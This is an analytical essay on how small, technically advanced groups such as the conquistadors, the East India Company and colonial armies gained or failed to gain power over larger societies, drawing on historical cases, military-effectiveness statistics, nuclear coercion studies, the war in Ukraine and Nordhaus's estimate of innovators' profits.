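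**Tenochtitlan, November 1519.** The Aztec capital stood on an island in a lake, and Kokotajlo puts its population at more than 200,000. The emperor Moctezuma let the Spaniards in, and they took him hostage and gave orders through him. Weapons mattered less here than his subjects' habit of obeying him, which Cortés could exploit while it lasted. It is uncertain how much Cortés controlled, because the main accounts come from him and his men, who had reasons to exaggerate. In a review of the historian Matthew Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Cañizares-Esguerra writes that all earlier histories assumed Cortés led the conquest, and that Restall rejects even this.

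**Expulsion, May to July 1520.** The governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés left some men in the capital, marched to the coast, defeated the force in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival and the city revolted. Moctezuma's people stopped obeying him, and he died soon after Cortés returned. The Spaniards had more soldiers, horses and guns than at the landing, but only a few thousand local allies, and they lost hundreds of men fighting their way out at night. Horses were of little use on the narrow causeways, where Aztec warriors could attack from canoes. The Spaniards survived because Tlaxcala, which could have destroyed them, took them in.

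Smallpox came to Mexico with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés. By then he had already won his first allies and entered the capital, so the disease cannot explain those successes. The epidemic of autumn 1520 killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor, who had ruled for about 80 days. Kokotajlo points out that it also struck Cortés's allies, so it did not simply remove one side's army. But many Spaniards were immune because they had survived smallpox as children, and the deaths of local rulers gave Cortés a say in who replaced them.

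For the siege of Tenochtitlan, from May to August 1521, Kokotajlo gives the attackers about 1,000 Spaniards, 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, 16 cannons and 13 boats, and the defenders 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. By these figures, between 1 in 80 and 1 in 200 of the attackers were Spanish. Spanish technology probably mattered most at this stage. A Spanish shipbuilder designed the 13 boats, which carried cannons and could break up fleets of canoes. This let the attackers stop food from reaching the island. But Tlaxcalan porters had carried the boats over the mountains in pieces, and local allies filled in the gaps that the defenders cut in the causeways. Hunger and disease caused many of the deaths inside the city.

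Cortés and 500 Spaniards did not topple the Aztec empire alone. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), credits tens of thousands of Mesoamericans who served as guides, translators and soldiers. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that local people saw the conflict as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary.

This makes the outcome of the siege less surprising, but it makes what happened next more surprising. About 99 percent of the coalition that defeated the Aztecs was local, yet the Spanish 1 percent ended up ruling the country. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to use the Spaniards and then discard them. He answers that the Spaniards' cunning was part of the reason, but that other things mattered more. One was probably that Spain could keep sending ships, while nobody in Mexico could strike back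 at Spain. Another was disease, which he allows may have helped the Spaniards betray their allies and dominate the region, even if it did little to win the siege. According to The New York Review of Books, the occupation directly or indirectly killed 90 percent of the population in less than a century.

The Tlaxcalans were rewarded for their help. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an informal essay, lists exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms. These were favours granted by a ruler, which suggests that the Tlaxcalans were not the senior partner in the victory.

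### Peru and the Portuguese ports

Pizarro reached Peru in 1532, after an epidemic and just as the emperor Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting, killed his retinue in an ambush and took him hostage. For months the Spaniards issued orders through him. Then they killed him, allied with some Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. They ruled through another emperor, Manco Inca, until he rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco.

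Guns and horses made it possible for the Spanish to ambush the Inca emperor Atahualpa, but they gained power from his capture because of how the empire was organised. His officials continued to obey him in captivity, so his captors could use him to command people who had never met a Spaniard. The Maya had no single ruler to capture, and their last independent kingdom survived until 1697. Central authority helps a state to raise an army, but it also makes the state easier to control once an invader has captured its ruler.

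The usual objection to these two cases is that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo first added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. His main counterexample is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 without help from plague or civil war. Afonso's enemies already had gunpowder and in several battles had more cannons than he did. He had better ships, some support from Portugal and, like Cortés, local allies.

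Afonso's victories show that a small force could beat larger ones without an epidemic. But he was trying to hold ports, not govern the millions of people who lived inland, and in 1513 he failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea. Cortés and Pizarro brought down empires, but they did so amid epidemics. Afonso's case therefore cannot settle what would have happened in Mexico without disease.

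### Sharman and Hoffman on European superiority

Kokotajlo treats the three conquests as part of a wider pattern of European success. The political scientist J. C. Sharman (2019) denies this pattern in *Empires of the Weak*, arguing that Europeans had no general military superiority over other civilisations in the early modern period.

In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman disputes the military revolution thesis, which holds that constant war in Europe produced better guns, drilled infantry and states that could pay for large armies, and that Europeans used these to conquer the world. He objects that the expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas were small, often private, and didn't have these advantages. He thinks Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to strong states. In much of Asia, they traded because a local ruler let them.

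Outside the Americas, early modern European powers often failed to win or keep territory. According to Macmillan's *Asians and Asian Commerce*, Europeans had political control in Asia at the time only in the Philippines, parts of Java and a few of the Spice Islands, and even the small state of Siam expelled the French in 1688. *Empires of the Weak*, a review in the Asian Review of Books, reports that Portugal and the Habsburgs spent huge sums in North Africa and gained little, and that Mombasa fell to the Omanis in 1698 despite its European-style fortress.

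The sea was different. Sharman, in *Gunboat Diplomacy*, accepts that European ships consistently beat Asian fleets, for three reasons:

- They carried heavier cannons, which could sink a ship from a distance, while Asian crews mostly used guns against people.
- Shipbuilders had made them sturdy enough for the North Atlantic, so small guns did them little damage.
- Better rigging let them sail closer to the wind, so their captains could often choose when to fight.

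The advantage shrank near the shore and in rivers, where Europeans often lost. But on the open sea it let the Portuguese run what one historian calls a protection racket. They made merchants buy passes and attacked ships that had none. In 1518 the king of Portugal earned more from spices than from Portugal itself.

Sharman nevertheless says that Europeans won the seas largely by default. Asian states could send large forces overseas. Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent fleets with up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa, and in the 1590s Japan moved more than 100,000 soldiers to Korea. But the great land empires lived mainly off their own territory and didn't think control of trade routes was worth fighting for. A ruler in Gujarat, in western India, called wars at sea "merchants' affairs". The Mughals, who ruled most of India, found it cheaper to bribe Europeans than to build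 a navy.

It is hard to tell whether Asian rulers who did not contest European power at sea were indifferent or weak, since a ruler who expected to lose there had good reason to call the sea unimportant. The Ottomans cared enough to send the sixteenth century's largest Indian Ocean expedition against the Portuguese in 1538, but it failed to dislodge them. Still, many Asian rulers profited from trade with Europeans, so they had less reason to fight them than Moctezuma did.

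The economic historian Philip Hoffman gives weapons a much larger role. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, he argues that by the eighteenth century Europeans dominated gunpowder technology, which let them fight at a distance with few men. China had invented gunpowder, and armies across Asia used it skilfully, but Hoffman argues that Europeans improved it more than anyone else because their rulers were competing in a winner-take-all tournament. He also takes up the question of why Europeans led in his 2015 book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*

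In Hoffman's model, two rulers can fight over a prize worth P. A ruler who fights pays a fixed cost b to set up an army, then decides how many units of resources to raise. The first ruler raises z1 units at a cost of c1 each, and the second raises z2 at c2 each. A ruler's unit cost is high if his subjects resist taxes. The first ruler wins with probability z1/(z1 + z2). If each ruler chooses his best amount given the other's choice, together they raise P/(c1 + c2) units.

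Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and both rulers pay 1 per unit. Each raises 25 units and has an even chance of winning, so each expects to gain 50 − 25 − 10 = 15, and both fight. If the second ruler pays 3 per unit instead, his best choice would give him a one in four chance of winning, worth 25, at a total cost of 28.75, so he stays out and there is no war.

Hoffman adds that rulers learn to make better weapons by spending money on them. Evenly matched rulers who fight often therefore improve their weapons quickly, while an emperor without serious rivals does not. For rulers to improve guns in this way, they must also be fighting the kind of enemy that guns work well against. China's main threat for long periods was nomadic cavalry, which early guns were too slow and clumsy to stop. Europe had frequent wars between similar states, rulers who could raise a lot of tax,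 and few barriers to copying a neighbour's new musket.

The model explains why a lead might arise, but it doesn't show that the lead caused the conquests. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, an interview with the History News Network, Hoffman asks why Europeans conquered 84 percent of the globe between 1492 and 1914. The historian Daniel Headrick opens *The Tools of Empire* (1981) by putting the share under European control at 35 percent in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. Europeans therefore gained more than half of that territory after 1800, when even Sharman agrees that Europe was ahead. Much of the earlier share was in the Americas, where disease was worst, or in thinly populated Siberia.

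Europeans probably had an unusual lead in some weapons well before 1800, especially at sea, as Hoffman argues, but Sharman is right that this lead rarely let them rule a strong state on land.

### The East India Company at Plassey

The most important exception to Sharman's picture is Bengal, one of the richest parts of India, which the English East India Company began to take over in 1757. The Company had a royal charter to trade, and it could also raise troops and make war. In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta, and the Company sent Robert Clive to retake it.

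At Plassey, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against the nawab's army of perhaps 50,000, which also had more artillery. But much of that army did not fight, because Mir Jafar, who commanded it, had agreed to stand aside in return for the throne. The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who had fallen out with the nawab, supported the plot. Clive's men also had a small technical advantage because they kept their gunpowder dry in a rainstorm that wet the nawab's. Only about two dozen of the Company's men died.

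Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers enormous sums. When a later nawab resisted, the Company beat him and his allies in a much harder battle at Buxar in 1764. The next year the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company could now pay Indian soldiers from these taxes, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men.

In terms of the four routes, the Company used wealth to gain force, force to gain legal authority, and authority to gain more wealth. Better weapons played only a small part in this. The Company's advantages were credit, regular pay for its troops, and a board of directors that outlasted its members, which spared it wars of succession. It also needed a rival court with an important general who could be bribed. *How the East Was Won* (2021) contrasts the success of European company-states in infiltrating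 the Mughal empire with their experience in China under the Qing dynasty. In 1757, when Mughal power was already breaking up, the Qing confined European traders to the port of Canton.

The East India Company's rule over millions of Indians did not make it stronger than the British state. Parliament began to regulate the Company in 1773, and the government took control of India from it in 1858.

### Steam, quinine and machine guns

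In the nineteenth century the technical gap became much wider, and European rule spread much faster. Headrick argues that historians had focused too much on why Europeans wanted colonies and too little on what made conquest cheap. He divides the process into three stages: steamboats and quinine let Europeans enter Asia and Africa, new guns let them conquer territory, and steamships, railways and telegraph cables helped them hold it.

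Steam removed the weakness near the shore that Sharman describes. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that the East India Company sent to the First Opium War (1839–1842), could carry heavy guns in about six feet of water and move against wind and current. In 1842 a British fleet with steamers went up the Yangtze to the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The Qing government soon made peace, giving up Hong Kong and opening five ports, but it continued to govern China.

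Quinine, a drug from the bark of a South American tree, protected Europeans from malaria. In 1832 an expedition went up the River Niger with 48 Europeans, and only nine survived. In 1854 another expedition up the river was told to take quinine every day, and none of its Europeans died. Until then, disease had protected much of Africa from Europeans, whereas in Mexico it had helped them conquer.

The gap in firepower was clearest at the battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898. About 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers with machine guns, modern rifles, artillery and gunboats faced about 50,000 men armed mostly with spears, swords and older guns. Around 10,000 of the defenders and about 50 of the attackers died. Britain then controlled Sudan for more than half a century.

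Technical superiority did bring rule here, and neither disease nor a lucky ambush explains the victory. But the victory also depended on a railway that the British had spent two years building across the desert to supply the army, and on soldiers who were mostly Egyptian or Sudanese. Governing also required local people. Around 1900, about a thousand senior civil servants ran British India, which had nearly 300 million inhabitants. They could do so only because a vast number of Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers carried out their orders.

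### Adwa and the spread of weapons

A lead in weapons lasts only until the other side gets the same weapons. The Māori of New Zealand bought muskets from traders and built fortifications to suit them, and *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* notes that they held off larger British forces in several battles. Aboriginal Australians, who lived in much smaller groups and had fewer chances to trade for guns, got far worse terms. The Māori bargained from a stronger position because of their weapons, but they still lost most of their land and their independence.

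Ethiopia kept its independence. Emperor Menelik II spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from Europeans, including the Italians, who hoped to make his country a protectorate. When Italy invaded, he brought together regional rulers who had often fought one another. About 17,000 Italian and Eritrean soldiers met an Ethiopian army of perhaps 100,000 at Adwa on March 1, 1896. Many of the Ethiopians had modern rifles. The Italian columns had advanced by night with poor maps and lost touch with each other, so the Ethiopians could defeat them separately. About 6,000 of the invading soldiers died, and later that year Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

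Italy was far more industrialised than Ethiopia, but the battle of Adwa depended on the weapons each side brought to it. Menelik did not need to manufacture rifles, because rival European countries would sell them to him. But in 1935 Italy invaded again, with aircraft and poison gas that Ethiopia could neither buy in time nor match, and occupied the country until 1941.

### What chosen cases can prove

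Kokotajlo says he did not pick his cases because they fit his argument. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that something similar must have happened elsewhere at about the same time, and then found Afonso. This is better than choosing three favourites from all of history. But he was looking for a success, and he would have needed to look equally hard for failures to avoid a biased sample.

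Many conquistador expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier failed to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. Hernando de Soto landed there in 1539 with more than 600 men and over 200 horses, and spent years looking for another empire like Peru's. He and about half of his men died on the expedition. When asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved or otherwise failed.

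With that guess, the success rate in the Americas is 2 out of 8 to 14, or about 14 to 25 percent. Kokotajlo would object that most of the failed parties never found an empire to attack. If we don't count those parties as attempts, the rate is 2 out of 2. The two successes were also not independent, since Pizarro had learned from Cortés, so they are weaker evidence than two separate trials would be.

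The conquests led by Cortés and Pizarro show that a small force can take over a much larger society. They also show that an invader does not have to be stronger than everyone else combined if it can recruit some of them. But hand-picked cases cannot show how often a technical lead is enough, however many there are. That requires a list of wars compiled without regard to who won.

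## Statistics on weapons, victory and coercion

Political scientists use datasets of past wars and battles to work out how often the better-equipped side won. The Correlates of War project, which began at the University of Michigan in the 1960s, covers wars between states since 1816. For single battles, many researchers use CDB90, a dataset that a private research organisation made for the US Army. The results of this research depend heavily on how researchers measure equipment and what they count as winning.

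### Measuring a lead and a victory

Most statistical studies of war measure a country's resources rather than its technology. They often use the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages the country's shares of the world's military spending, soldiers, energy use, iron and steel production, city dwellers and total population. A country with 12 percent of the world's soldiers and 6 percent of each of the other five would score 7 percent, or 0.07. The index mainly measures size. Steinback and Childs (2023), in *The Deficiency of Disparity*, point out that it counts wasted energy as strength, which inflated the Soviet Union's score. Japan won the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 although Russia's score, 0.11, was more than double Japan's.

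Studies that do include technology use the word in two senses, which the military historian Shawn Woodford explains in the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016). Systemic technology is the general state of weapons in a period. For example, many scholars think that machine guns helped defenders everywhere and that tanks later helped attackers. Dyadic technology is how much better one side's weapons are than the other's, so only dyadic measures capture a technical lead. One crude measure is the age of the designs, which ignores radios, spare parts and mechanical reliability. By this measure, an army whose tanks entered service in 1980, on average, has an 18-year lead over one whose tanks date from 1962.

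Winning is also hard to define. In 1973, Egypt attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal. Israel ended up surrounding an Egyptian army, but Egypt's President Sadat gained standing in the Arab world, so each side won something. To avoid such judgments, *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (Biddle and Long, 2004) uses the loss-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. A low ratio means the attacker fought well, but it does not show who held the ground afterwards, let alone who achieved their war aims.

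The numbers in the dataset are unreliable. In 1984, Army reviewers checked 159 entries from eight of its battles and found 67 percent wrong and another 18 percent questionable. The Army then revised the dataset twice. Biddle and Long removed duplicate battles, leaving 381 since 1900. They also checked 33 entries against official histories and corrected six that were off by 20 percent or more. Random errors like these make real patterns harder to find, but they should not create false ones. A bigger problem for studying technical superiority is that CDB90 records how many tanks and guns each side had but not which models.

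### Biddle and the modern system

In *Military Power* (2006, first published 2004), Biddle argues that the standard measures of capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting military outcomes. Expert forecasts have not been much better. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the most accurate forecast of American casualties was more than twice the real number, most were over ten times too high, and some official projections were over 200 times too high.

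The coin-flip result mostly concerns quantities such as population, troops and military spending, so it is weaker evidence against technical superiority than it sounds. In *Military Power*, Biddle also tested measures of technology, including how sophisticated one side's weapons were compared with the other's, and found that they were only weakly related to the outcomes of battles. Biddle thinks this weak average relationship hides a strong one in some cases.

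Biddle's explanation starts from the growing deadliness of weapons, which by 1914 had made it suicidal for a mass of soldiers to cross open ground under fire. By 1918, the armies on the Western Front had worked out methods for surviving, which he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, hide, and use hills and buildings as shields. A missile that can destroy any tank its crew can see is much less useful against a tank behind a ridge. Some soldiers fire to make the enemy take cover while others move. Small groups pick their own routes, and infantry, tanks and artillery cover one another's weaknesses. On a larger scale, defenders arrange their positions in depth and keep troops in reserve, while attackers concentrate at a few points and accept risks elsewhere.

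Biddle picked two battles that should have gone the other way if equipment decided the result. In March 1918, the Germans attacked on the Somme with few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, and they broke through a shallow British defence. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen in Normandy with far more men, tanks and aircraft than the Germans. But they advanced on a narrow front, in the open, and a deep, well-hidden defence with large reserves stopped them.

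Biddle also used a computer simulation to change tactics while keeping the weapons the same. After the Gulf War, researchers had reconstructed, minute by minute, a desert battle in which an American armoured cavalry regiment attacked an Iraqi division. When he ran the battle with the Iraqis' real tactics, the Americans lost 2 armoured vehicles. When he corrected the Iraqis' tactical mistakes, the Americans lost 48.3. Correcting only one mistake did not save the Iraqis, because the Americans could use their weapons to exploit the others. So advanced weapons made a great difference in this battle, but how much depended on the enemy's tactics. The figures are only as reliable as the simulation, which the Defense Department had built for other purposes.

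If the modern system works so well, one might expect every army to copy it. Biddle gives several reasons why many cannot:

- Defence in depth means giving up land at first, which is politically painful, especially for a small country.
- Dictators fear junior officers who act on their own initiative.
- Soldiers and officers from different classes or ethnic groups may not trust one another enough to work in this way.
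- Conscripts who serve for a short time leave before they have mastered it.

As weapons become deadlier, armies that cannot use the modern system fall further behind those that can, but battles between armies that both use it change surprisingly little.

### Schooling, coups and wealth

The standard datasets do not record tactics, so Biddle and Long looked for traits of countries that might produce good tactics. They measured human capital (a population's skills and education) by years of schooling, and relations between soldiers and civilians by the number of coups in the five years before a war. In their main model, attackers suffered fewer casualties for each one they inflicted when their country had more schooling or fewer coups. Adding these traits and cultural background to a model with only numbers, weapons and democracy raised the share of the variation it explained from 4 percent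 to 42 percent.

Most of the improvement came from culture, which Biddle and Long measured by each country's main religion. The two strongest cultural results came from American battles against Japan and North Korea and from Israeli battles against Arab forces, so something else about those countries might explain them. Without the cultural variables, the model explains only 8 percent of the variation, and schooling no longer has a statistically significant effect. The effect of coups remains, but *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* objects that a country may have few coups either because its officers accept civilian rule or because its ruler feared them and crippled the army.

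The numbers of tanks and aircraft had no significant effect in any version of the model. But Biddle and Long added both sides' tanks together, so they tested whether battles with many tanks favour attackers, not whether the side with better tanks wins.

In 2010 the political scientist Michael Beckley reanalysed the same battles with income per person added to the model and came to a different conclusion. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the more economically developed side consistently fought better, soldier for soldier. With income accounted for, schooling and most of the cultural differences had no significant effect, democracy seemed to make armies worse, and coups still did harm. Military spending per soldier also lost its effect in the full model, which suggests that a poor country cannot simply buy an effective army. The link between development and fighting well held when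 Beckley used energy or steel per person instead of income, and when he looked at a separate set of wars.

Beckley's explanation is that rich economies produce both better equipment and more skilful soldiers. In the Gulf War, shells from Iraq's Soviet-designed T-72 tanks often failed to damage American tanks, even from within 500 metres. Soviet crews got little practice because their equipment wore out so fast that commanders kept it in storage for most of the year.

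Beckley also considers the coin-flip tests unfair. Army size measures quantity while a casualty ratio measures quality, and they can favor different sides. Suppose an army of 10,000 inflicts four casualties for each one it suffers, against an enemy with 50,000 soldiers. By the time it has lost everyone, the enemy has lost 40,000 and still has 10,000 left, so the smaller army loses despite fighting four times as well. He adds that a government facing certain defeat usually gives in without a war. The wars that do happen are therefore mostly ones whose outcome was uncertain, and records of wars leave out many of the disputes in which superior power worked best.

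| Researchers | What they compare | Measure of success | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biddle | Total resources | Victory or defeat | Little better than chance |
| Biddle | Sophistication of weapons | Outcomes of battles | Weak relationship |
| Biddle and Long | Schooling, coups and culture | Casualty ratio | All three matter in the main model |
| Beckley | Income per person | Casualty ratio | The richer side fights better |

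Biddle and Beckley disagree less than it seems. A country with a huge economy can still be poor per person, so total resources might predict little while income per person predicts a lot. Wealth might also be one reason some armies master the modern system. They do disagree about whether education and culture matter apart from wealth, and about how often a poor army can fight well. Biddle stresses the skill of the badly equipped North Vietnamese, while Beckley treats them as a rare exception. Neither isolates the effect of a technical lead, because rich countries have better mechanics, officers and supply systems as well as better weapons.

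Other researchers dispute the coin-flip claim. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compares wealth, democracy and relative military capability, and finds that capability is the strongest and most consistent predictor of victory in wars between states. But Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, report that relative power often predicts outcomes poorly. They also find that countries that started wars won more than 70 percent of them before 1900, but only a third of the 23 wars between 1945 and 1991. If governments start wars because they expect to win, they have become much worse at judging their chances. With only 23 wars in the later period, though, the exact share means little.

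### Winning battles and losing wars

Biddle's theory is about armies that fight to control territory, and it leaves out guerrilla war. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger, in a 2001 article and his 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars*. He multiplied the size of each side's armed forces by its population, then halved the stronger side's result because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the stronger side's halved result was still at least five times the weaker side's.

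The stronger side won about 70 percent of these wars. But its success rate fell from 88 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to about 80 percent in the second half, 65 percent in the first half of the twentieth century and slightly under 50 percent after 1950.

Arreguín-Toft attributes the defeats to strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla war, aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. When both sides used the same type of strategy, the stronger side won about three-quarters of the time. When one side fought directly and the other indirectly, the weaker side won more than 60 percent of the time. A strong army can quickly defeat a weak one that fights in the open, but if the weak one hides, the war drags on until people in the stronger country lose patience.

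These data cannot show how much technology matters, because they measure numbers of soldiers and people rather than weapons. They also cannot isolate the effect of strategy, because a rebel group with loyal villagers and a safe base across the border is more likely to choose guerrilla war, and those advantages would help it win anyway.

Some technology may even have made guerrillas harder to defeat. Nineteenth-century armies got much of their food from the countryside, so soldiers dealt constantly with local people and got to know them. Armies that depend on vehicles and long supply lines have less contact with villagers and may find it harder to tell guerrillas from civilians. This might help explain why governments have lost to insurgents more often since the First World War.

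**Vietnam.** The United States had far better weapons than its opponents and more than 500,000 troops in South Vietnam by 1968. In the Tet offensive that year, the Vietcong attacked towns across the country, hoping to set off an uprising against the government. No uprising came, and Biddle and Long write that the Vietcong's losses essentially destroyed them as a military force. But the offensive also turned many Americans against the war. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and two years later North Vietnam conquered the South with a conventional army that had tanks and heavy artillery. When an American colonel later told a North Vietnamese officer that the North Vietnamese had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield, the officer replied that this might be true but was irrelevant.

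**Afghanistan.** In 2001, American bombers helped local allies overthrow the Taliban government within about two months, but bombing alone was not enough. In a battle Biddle describes near the village of Bai Beche, Taliban fighters survived more than two days of air strikes, and the allied Northern Alliance had to overrun them on the ground. The Taliban leaders then regrouped in Pakistan, where, as Steinback and Childs note, the United States was unwilling to finish them off because of other strategic concerns. Over the next twenty years the United States spent more than $80 billion on Afghan security forces, but it could not give the new government enough authority to survive alone, and those forces collapsed within weeks when American troops withdrew in 2021.

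### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had the atomic bomb from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This technical lead is harder to dismiss as too small or of the wrong kind than the leads in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

The American nuclear monopoly probably brought some benefits. Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though the Soviet Union also declared war on Japan that week, and historians disagree about which mattered more. In 1946 the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from northern Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for bases on the straits that lead to the Black Sea. President Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have found no record of one. The bomb may also have deterred Stalin from invading Western Europe, but it is unclear whether he ever intended to.

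The United States got much less in places that Soviet troops already occupied. Before a conference in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, easier to deal with. Molotov joked about the bomb and made few concessions, and the conference ended without agreement. By 1949 communist governments controlled Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The western allies got through the blockade mainly by flying in food and coal.

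The American atomic monopoly was a smaller advantage in practice than it sounds. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. It could have wrecked several Soviet cities with these bombs, but probably could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning much of Europe. Stalin also had good reason to doubt that Truman would start an atomic war over who governed Czechoslovakia. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he did not want to look frightened.

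### Threats by nuclear and non-nuclear states

In a 2013 article, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. They used a dataset of about 200 threats between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded a change from another, such as giving up territory, and threatened to use force if it refused. Nuclear states got their way about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for other states. Nuclear states may demand more, so their lower success rate does not show that nuclear weapons weaken a threat. But after accounting for several other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no significant advantage for nuclear states.

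Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result in their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. An army can seize and hold a disputed province, whereas a nuclear weapon can only devastate it. A state that used one over a minor dispute would also do itself great harm, for example by losing allies, so the other side does not believe the threat. A threat to retaliate against an invasion is much easier to believe. Nuclear weapons therefore help a state protect what it already has but not take what belongs to others.

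Critics reply that the dataset leaves out successes in which a country gives way to a nuclear-armed neighbour before anyone makes an explicit threat. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, instead studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. He found that states with more warheads than their opponents achieved their basic goals a little more than half the time, compared with about 15 percent of the time for those with fewer. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found in 2009 that nuclear states were also more likely to prevail in crises against states without nuclear weapons.

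The findings are partly compatible, because a state can win a crisis by stopping its opponent from changing anything. Kroenig's sample is also small, and a state with more warheads often has a stronger conventional army. The critics make it plausible that nuclear superiority gives a state some bargaining power, but they do not show that it lets the state dictate terms.

### The war in Ukraine

Biddle's theory fits both sides' failed offensives in Ukraine well. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, it had several times Ukraine's population and defence budget, and many analysts expected Kyiv to fall within days. Steinback and Childs blame Russia's failure on poor readiness, low morale and obsolete doctrine, while Western equipment, training and intelligence gave Ukraine an advantage in quality. In 2023, Ukrainian brigades attacked in the south with modern Western tanks,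 but Russian minefields and defences in depth stopped them after only a few miles.

Since then, small drones have changed the fighting more than tanks did. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's explosive drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the place and the operators' skill. Drones worked best when combined with artillery, as Biddle's account of combined arms would predict.

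Drones may still be a problem for his theory, since the modern system depends on hiding, and a soldier near the front can now expect a camera overhead for much of the day. Troops have adapted by spreading out even more and moving in groups of two or three, which helps them survive but makes it hard to gather enough soldiers to break through. In June 2025, Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that Russia had taken less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory since January 2024 and had suffered about 950,000 casualties since the invasion began. Cheap technology had made conquest extremely deadly for the larger side but had not enabled the smaller side to win back the territory it had lost.

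Neither Russia nor Ukraine has kept a technical lead in drones for long. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming, and Ukraine was flying its own within months. Ukraine's lead at sea lasted longer. It had almost no navy, but it used missiles and explosive drone boats to drive the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea, so that cargo ships could sail from Odesa again. It could not retake Crimea with these weapons, because that would require soldiers on land.

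## Who gains from an invention

Russia and Ukraine each lost their lead in drones because the other copied it, and inventors in peacetime face the same problem. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can charge almost the old price until its competitors catch up. After that, customers get most of the saving. Whether innovators can buy political control therefore depends partly on how rich their inventions make them.

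### Nordhaus's estimate

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how much American innovators kept of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. He called these Schumpeterian profits after Joseph Schumpeter, an economist who put innovation at the centre of economic growth.

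His model starts with one invention. Suppose a machine part costs $10 to make and competition keeps its price at $10. An inventor finds a way to make it for $8 and can keep a fraction a of the saving. If a is 0.2, the inventor charges $8.40, earns 40 cents on each part and saves the buyer $1.60. The inventor's share then shrinks at a rate d each year, as patents expire and rivals copy the invention or come up with something better. After t years, the inventor keeps a·e^(−dt) of the saving.

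In a real industry, new inventions arrive while the profits from old ones fade. If productivity grows at a steady rate h, the extra profit settles at this fraction of costs:

extra profit margin = a·h/(d − h)

The formula comes from adding up past improvements. Costs t years ago were e^(ht) times today's, so that year's improvements saved h·e^(ht) times today's costs. Innovators still keep a fraction a·e^(−dt) of that saving, which is a·h·e^(−(d − h)t) times today's costs. Over all past years, these multiples add up to a·h/(d − h) if d is larger than h.

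Nordhaus illustrates this with a = 0.2, h = 0.018 and d = 0.08. The top of the fraction is then 0.0036 and the bottom is 0.062, so the extra margin is 5.8 percent. The margin is very sensitive to erosion, and would be only 2 percent if d were 0.2.

To estimate how much of an invention's benefit innovators keep, Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth in American businesses outside farming. If innovators keep much of the benefit, margins should be clearly higher when productivity is growing fast, but they were only slightly higher. He concluded that innovators kept about 7 percent of the benefit at first. He assumed that this share shrank by 20 percent a year, which fits data on how quickly owners let their patents lapse. He estimated that innovators kept 2.2 percent of the total benefit over the whole life of an invention, and that consumers got most of the rest through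 lower prices.

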